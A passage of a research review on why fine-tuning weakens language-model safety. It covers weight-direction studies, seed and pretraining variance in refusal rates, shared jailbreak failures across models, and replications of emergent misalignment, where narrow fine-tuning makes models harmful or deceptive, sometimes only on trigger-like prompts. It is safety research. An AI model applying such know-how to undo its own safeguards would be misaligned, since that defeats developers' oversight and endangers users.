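If conflict is persistent, harm should grow with longer training. It did in Zhang's experiments, where Llama's harm rate after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics rose from 7.6% at five epochs to 9.4% at ten and 14.5% at twenty. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on Dolly at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, where extra epochs reduced the rate from 15.56% to 8.56%. Their schedule lowered the learning rate during training, so updates were smaller in later epochs. The datasets and tests also differed, so it's hard to tell which result is more typical.

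### Cumulative drift

Small conflicts could add up over a run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, looked for this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracking the change in its weights. They created two "danger" directions by fine-tuning the model on unsafe answers, and a safety direction by training it with DPO to prefer safe ones. At each step t, they measured how far the model had moved in a direction V of length 1:

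p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V

Movement in both danger directions increased steadily, while movement in the safety direction stayed near zero. The model's safety score, measured by a reward model, fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights covered most of the distance, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. This late drop is what you would expect if the model had reached the edge of a safety basin.

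However, the danger directions may not represent danger alone. Wang and colleagues created them by supervised fine-tuning, the same method they used to train on Dolly, but they created the safety direction with DPO. Some of the overlap could reflect general effects of supervised fine-tuning on this model, such as changes in the style or length of its answers. Moving the weights in a danger direction made the model less safe, so these directions do affect safety. Comparing them with a direction from supervised training that uses harmless answers and preserves refusals would show how much of the overlap is specific to harm.

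### Does safety have its own directions?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether any set of directions in the weights is specific to safety. They found the strongest directions in the weight changes that had turned five base models into chat models. They did the same for models they had trained specifically on safe answers.

Next they fine-tuned the safer models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the strongest directions. Both kinds of update had about the same share of their squared length in those directions. Keeping the strongest directions led to higher mathematical accuracy after the mathematics training, and more harmfulness after the harmful training, than keeping random directions did. The two kinds of update behaved similarly, which suggests that the strongest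 directions are not specific to safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues also deleted these directions from an update learned from a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together, and the team concluded that constraining such directions "regulates the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature".

This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang's results, because a direction can hurt safety at one point in training without being a safety direction everywhere. Ponkshe and colleagues used fixed directions from earlier training, while Zhang's method recomputes the safety gradient at every step and acts only when there is a conflict.

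The findings are harder to reconcile with AsFT, which adds a penalty on movement at right angles to the alignment direction:

L = L_task + λ‖ΔW⊥‖²

AsFT penalises ΔW⊥, the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction, with strength λ. Increasing λ reduced harmful responses, while penalising movement along the alignment direction did not. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that direction matters. But if the alignment direction is a single line among millions of possible directions, nearly all movement is at right angles to it. The first penalty then limits almost all movement and the second almost none, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of distance. Separating them would require a third run with an equally strong penalty on total distance. Most of these runs also included 10% harmful data. On a clean news-classification dataset,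 the harmful score was only 2.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, so AsFT had little damage to prevent, and its score was 1.6%.

### Stability or distance?

Better settings may protect safety by making training more stable, as the optimisation view holds, or by keeping the weights closer to the original model. A lower learning rate does both, as does a larger batch unless extra epochs make up for the fewer steps. In Kim's tests on Dolly, the harmful-response rate was 3.72% with LoRA, which limits how much the weights can change, and 9.62% with gradient clipping.

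Kim and colleagues call the successful settings stable, but their evidence is about harmfulness, usefulness and distance from the original weights. They found that more distant models tended to be more harmful. They don't report loss spikes, gradient norms or curvature during training, any of which would have shown whether the harmful runs were less stable.

Several existing experiments separate stability from distance in part:

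- Kim and colleagues mixed a fine-tuned model's weights with the original weights. An equal mixture apparently brought the harmful-response rate below 3%. Mixing shortens the distance without changing anything about how training ran, so distance can matter by itself.
- The random-noise test changed the weights without any training and still destroyed safety, so instability isn't necessary.
- A penalty on large weight changes left the rate on Dolly at 14.42%, close to the original 15.96%. It also lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 3.81, so it did affect the model. This counts against distance as a full explanation, though the paper gives neither the strength of the penalty nor the distance that remained.
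- Zhang's method removes only a few directions from each gradient, typically about 10 out of thousands. If those directions were random, the gradient would be less than 1% shorter. The large improvement in safety therefore probably comes from a change of direction rather than a shorter path.

DPO can also reduce refusals through likelihood displacement, which happens even when the optimiser follows the loss perfectly. Together, these results suggest that safety depends mainly on which weights training reaches. An unstable run can reach unsafe weights, but so can a long, smooth run on data that conflicts with refusals.

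Instability could still do some damage of its own. For gradient descent, adding curvature to the earlier estimate gives the change in safety loss from one step:

−η gₛ · g + ½η² gᵀHₛg

where Hₛ is the Hessian of the safety loss. The first term is the conflict, and the second is the damage from taking a step that is too long for a curved loss. Suppose an engineer halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps. If the gradients stay similar, the total from the first term stays the same, while the total from the second is halved. An improvement in safety would then be evidence that large steps do harm beyond the distance they cover.

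A fuller experiment would start several runs from the same chat model, with the same examples in the same order, at learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Researchers would save each model when its weights had moved a set distance from the start, rather than after a set number of epochs. They would then compare the harmful-response rates of models that had moved the same distance and had similar task loss. They would also record gradient norms and critical sharpness to check which runs were unstable.

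Two additions would make the test stronger. The first would use the highest learning rate but pull the weights back whenever a step took them past the set distance, which keeps the large steps but limits how far the weights can move. The second would multiply the weight change from the smoothest run by 1.5 or 2, which increases the distance without adding instability. If stability matters most, the first set of models should be unsafe and the second safe; if distance matters most, the results should be reversed. Running both additions on Dolly and ORCA, with several seeds, would show how much the answer depends on the data.

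### What an average leaves out

All of these comparisons use an average over many requests, which can hide serious failures on a few. Even Kim's rate of 2.70% means the model answered 14 harmful requests, which could be spread over many subjects or concentrated in one. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten requests each, so a model that answered every request in one category and refused everything else would have a harmful-response rate of only 2.3%.

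Training methods that limit the average safety loss have the same weakness. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, measure how much fine-tuning has reduced the probability of the safe response y to each prompt x:

Δ = log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x)

where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. Suppose the safe response becomes less likely on 10% of prompts, with Δ = 1, and the other 90% don't change. The average Δ is 0.1, which may look acceptable. But on the affected prompts, a refusal that had a 90% chance now has a 33% chance. Improvements elsewhere can hide even more damage, because a negative Δ on an easy prompt cancels a positive one on a hard prompt.

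Their alternative, a chance constraint, limits the share of prompts that get noticeably worse. In their main experiments, at most 5% of prompts may have a Δ above 0.1. The example above breaks this rule because Δ is above 0.1 for 10% of its prompts.

Counting prompts gives the optimiser no useful gradient, since a prompt either passes the limit or doesn't. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp:

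max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1))

A prompt that hasn't changed scores 0, one at the limit scores 1, and one with Δ = 5 scores 50. The average score must stay below 0.05. The ramp is stricter than the count, which would allow the worst 5% of prompts to fail completely. If 1% of prompts had Δ = 5 and the rest didn't change, the count would stay within its limit, but the ramp would average 0.5, ten times the allowed average. When an update would break the constraint, the method changes the update's direction just enough to satisfy it.

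The main experiments used training data that was half harmful, so they provide little evidence of how much the constraint helps with harmless data. It also protects only the kinds of prompt in the safety dataset. The simplest lesson for engineers evaluating a finished model is to report results by category and list the requests that the original model refused but the new one answers.

### Safety training that persisted

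Later training doesn't always undo safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents that carry out tasks with simulated tools. Safety mostly meant acting carefully on legitimate requests, such as checking which files are important before deleting any, rather than refusing harmful ones.

Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first on safety and then on helpfulness. Each model trained on 72 tasks and took its tests on another 72, with three seeds. To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

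persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. On average, 84% of the gain from safety training (S_safe − S_help) persisted after helpfulness training. For example, if S_help were 1.0 and S_safe were 2.0, S_both would be 1.84.

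Plaut had expected a large loss, as in earlier work on chat models, and suggests that safety and helpfulness may overlap more for agents. But safer models were generally less helpful across training orders, and training on both goals at once didn't produce a model that was clearly better at both. Plaut presents the result as evidence about a different setting that doesn't contradict the work on refusals.

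The training method may also have helped preserve the safety training. DPO penalises movement away from a reference model, and in the second stage that reference was the safety-trained model. All the runs used LoRA. Both stages used the same 72 training tasks, so the second stage introduced no unfamiliar kind of request. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on Dolly has no such reference model and introduces new answers. Repeating the helpfulness stage with supervised training, or with a weaker penalty and new tasks, would show whether the safety training was durable or whether the second stage kept the model close to its reference.

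## Whether one run's safety test holds for another

Many of the harmful-response rates in the previous section came from a single fine-tuning run per method. A safety test measures the behavior of one model, but calling a method safe means predicting how the next model trained that way will behave. That model may behave differently because its answers are sampled at random, because fine-tuning used another seed, or because it started from another pretraining run.

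### Asking one model twice

A model's refusals vary even without retraining, because chat software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5% to 12%, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, which means that much of the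 instability involves requests whose harm is debatable.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from all the samples 92.5% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of requests partly cancels the errors on individual requests, and taking more samples per request reduces those errors further. But no number of samples from one run can show what another training run would have produced.

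### New fine-tuning seeds

The Dolly and Alpaca runs by Fraser and colleagues, described earlier, also show how much safety varies between seeds. The team trained Mistral-7B as well as Llama-3.2-1B, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested the models after every epoch. In all four combinations, the models became substantially more harmful than they were before fine-tuning, so the loss of safety was repeatable.

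The size of the loss was less repeatable. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, or from about 321 to 361 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. The team sampled these responses at temperature 0.7, so the range reflects both training and sampling randomness. Sampling noise alone would typically spread five scores over 0.05 at most, which suggests that the training seed contributed too. However, this was the widest of about 20 such ranges, so its width is partly due to chance.

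Seeds can also change the outcome of a comparison. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that the seed had a smaller effect on harmful responses when training Qwen3-8B to refuse. At matching epochs, the harmful-response rate differed between two seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points. The rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points, so measuring a method's side effects may take more repeated runs than measuring its main effect. Both differences come from only two seeds, and other seeds could differ by more.

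### A new pretraining run

Those experiments changed the seed only after pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues also varied the pretraining run. They started with 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe. A recipe fixes the sources, filtering and mixture of the text. They then gave every model the same safety training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, using two post-training seeds, which produced 150 models.

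The team then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 harmful requests worded to get past refusals. For each model and request, they recorded the share of responses that weren't refusals, then correlated these shares between pairs of models.

Sampling noise lowers the correlation even between two identical models. If a model answers a prompt half the time, the share measured from 20 responses will typically be off by about 0.11. To correct for this, the team estimated each model's reliability ρ, the correlation expected between two separate sets of 20 responses from the same model. The corrected correlation between models a and b is

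r_corrected = r / √(ρₐρ_b)

The reliability ρ of each model's results was estimated by correlating its odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones. Each half contains only ten responses, so the correlation h between the halves underestimates the reliability of the full set, and the formula ρ = 2h/(1 + h) corrects for this. If h is 0.90 for both models, ρ is 0.947, and adjusting for that reliability raises an observed correlation of 0.90 between the models to 0.95.

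The table shows the corrected correlations. For the prompts that one model answers at least 90% of the time, the last column gives the share that the other model also answers at least 90% of the time.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

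A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Both drops occurred for all 25 recipes. The first drop also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with a different safety dataset.

The judge model missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar responses, it could have inflated the agreement between models from the same pretraining run. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses without knowing which model had written them. Before any correction for noise, the gap in agreement between same-run pairs and other pairs was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The judge's errors may therefore exaggerate the effect, but they probably don't account for all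 of it.

### Repeating the same seed

A pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, but runs from the same seed can still produce different models. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed. After safety training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For models with the same data recipe, the average correlation was 0.814 with different seeds and 0.985 with a shared pretraining run. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference.

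The cause is probably the order-dependent rounding described earlier. In a short test of runs with identical seeds and settings, nearly all weight matrices differed after one step, by about 2.5 millionths of their length. By the end of a full run, the repeated model was 94% as far from the original as a model with a different seed would be. A developer who wants the same model again has to save its weights, because the seed and data aren't enough to reproduce it.

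### Which prompts fail and how often

The correlation of 0.984 seems to conflict with Fraser's wide range of scores. But correlation measures whether two models fail on the same prompts, and Fraser's score measures how often a model fails overall. Suppose three models answer four harmful prompts at these rates:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
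| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

A and B have a correlation of 1, although B's average is 10 points higher. A and C have the same average but a correlation of −1.

Chang and colleagues analysed the average rate separately. The data recipe accounted for 49% of its variance across models (95% interval 12–70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16–59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11–37%). These estimates are rough. The choice of data may have the largest effect on how many prompts fail, although it has little effect on which ones do.

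The seeds in the two studies also controlled different things. Chang's post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. Fraser's runs used LoRA, where the seed normally also sets the starting values of the added matrices. Fraser's fine-tuning reduced refusals, while Chang's taught the model to refuse, which could also affect how much the results vary. A new seed can leave the ranking of prompts almost unchanged and still move the overall rate by several points.

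Comparing pretraining data using one model per recipe is unreliable. When Chang and colleagues picked one model from each of two recipes, the order of the two models' rates was the reverse of the order of the recipes' six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A single model's rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the spread between recipes. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

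Repeating the safety training took about 30 GPU-hours for these models, compared with about 745 for pretraining. But repeating only the safety training misses most of the variation in which prompts fail. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. A new pretraining run therefore needs its own adversarial testing, at least at this size. The study didn't include models above 1 billion parameters.

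### Equal scores before more training

A safety test may also fail to predict how a model will respond to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on different texts for 500 million tokens, about 1% of the number it had already seen. One branch was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

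After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two branches scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The same DPO stage then reduced the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety branch's by 24.0. This difference nearly disappeared when the extra text made up only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training.

The average difference was 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds. The 95% interval is about 6 to 10 points, so three seeds can be enough when an effect is large and the runs agree. But these seeds covered only fine-tuning and evaluation, and Chang's results suggest that repeating the pretraining could add more variation. The team also found the effect in a second model family, which makes it less likely to be a fluke of one pretraining run.

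### Does emergent misalignment repeat?

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported it in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions selected after the results were known, but 6% on 48 questions selected in advance.

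Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. A judge model scored completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best aligned. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored, for the five models with a statistically significant drop (marked with an asterisk) on at least one seed.

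| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 671 billion parameters | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models show the effect consistently. But counting significant results exaggerates how much the seeds disagree. All five models got worse on both seeds, and Llama's non-significant 0.99 is almost the same as Qwen's significant 1.02. *Why2Speak* also found that a significant result within one run may not hold in the next.

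Misalignment also appeared at different points in different runs. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so reusing the first run's stopping point would have stopped the second run too late. Early stopping still avoided the problem in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught.

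It isn't clear that a different learning schedule can separate the skill from the misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried several schedules on one narrow task and found no strong runs with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Early stopping may work by limiting how much the model learns rather than by leading it to a better solution.

The training data mattered more than the seed in one comparison. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned. Some test questions concerned safety and harm, as did the medical advice, so the experiment was a less demanding test of whether bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects.

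Larger models may also be more susceptible. In the code experiments, only models with more than 200 billion parameters showed a significant effect on both seeds. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight open models on 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with size. Its error bars don't include variation between training runs, because repeating all 104 combinations would have taken too much computation. The two studies also used different models and datasets, so it remains unclear whether size matters.

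Other attempts have mostly found some effect, but its size varies widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson (2025), who found misalignment rates well below 1%, though still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. It also cites Tice and colleagues (2026), who found the effect with all four of their pretraining datasets.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the team matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again. If the team hadn't checked the data, the recovery would have looked lasting, even across repeated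 runs with new seeds.

### Comparing methods with three seeds each

Researchers often use three seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) and *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) both report averages over three runs. Suppose two safety methods give these harmful-response rates, each measured on 440 prompts:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
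|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| B | 12% | 15% | 9% | 12% | 3 points |

B looks better by 5 points. The standard error of that difference is

√(3²/3 + 3²/3) = 2.4 points

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from −1.8 to 11.8 points, so the data are compatible with no difference. Pooling the 1,320 responses per method and treating them as independent would narrow the interval to between 2.3 and 7.7 points. That result would seem conclusive, but it would leave out the variation that a new training run would add.

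With one run per method, a researcher could also have gotten 14% for A and 15% for B and ranked the methods the wrong way round. Even if all three of A's rates were higher than all three of B's, a two-sided test based only on their order couldn't reach the usual 5% significance level. Six runs can be assigned three to each method in 20 ways, and in two of those, all of one method's rates are higher than all of the other's, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

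Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a formula for the number of runs per method needed to detect a difference Δ with 90% probability at the 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2(3.24σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. In the example, σ is 3 and Δ is 5, so each method needs about eight runs. The true number is slightly higher because the formula treats σ as known, and three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

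Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs had accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a larger spread than any effect of data or recipe they were studying. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They measured accuracy rather than safety, but the same calculation applies to safety scores.

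Two of those scores are almost identical and the third is much lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. An average is a poor guide to such failures. If one run in ten produces an unsafe model, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will produce one, and a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Repeated runs therefore can't replace a thorough test of the model that will be released.

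An error bar should account for variation across both runs and prompts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) trained with five seeds and used a two-level bootstrap. This method draws five seeds at random with replacement, draws prompts within each chosen seed, and recomputes the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result could vary. With five seeds, the method still understates the variance between runs by about a fifth, but that is much better than ignoring this variance.

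A treatment can have a real average effect even when individual results vary widely. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained five models with five seeds each. In one condition, misalignment fell by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6. The standard deviation measures how much individual results differ, and the uncertainty in an average of 25 results is much smaller. But this standard deviation combines differences between models with differences between seeds, so a developer can't use it to predict how much a single model's results would vary.

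### Developers' own training runs

Developers publish safety results for new models in reports called system cards. None of the studies above checked the 2025 and 2026 cards for training instability that affected safety training, or for safety tests of a model that had collapsed and recovered, so they don't show whether the cards report such cases.

Experiments by outside researchers on commercial models can't easily fill this gap. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell, while the open models' scores rose. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model responds, which would hide the effect of the training itself.

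The closest evidence on recovery comes from models that learned bad behaviour in an otherwise ordinary run. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100 to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, with three seeds for each amount. After the second step, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but they still gave some when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training data.

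A model that recovers from a collapse could likewise pass a standard test while keeping some of the damage. To find out, a developer could save a checkpoint before a collapse and train two branches from it, one that collapses and recovers and one that stays stable. Once the branches had similar rewards and general ability, the developer would compare their refusals prompt by prompt. The test set should include prompts like those the policy was training on when it collapsed, since the standard questions could miss the damage.
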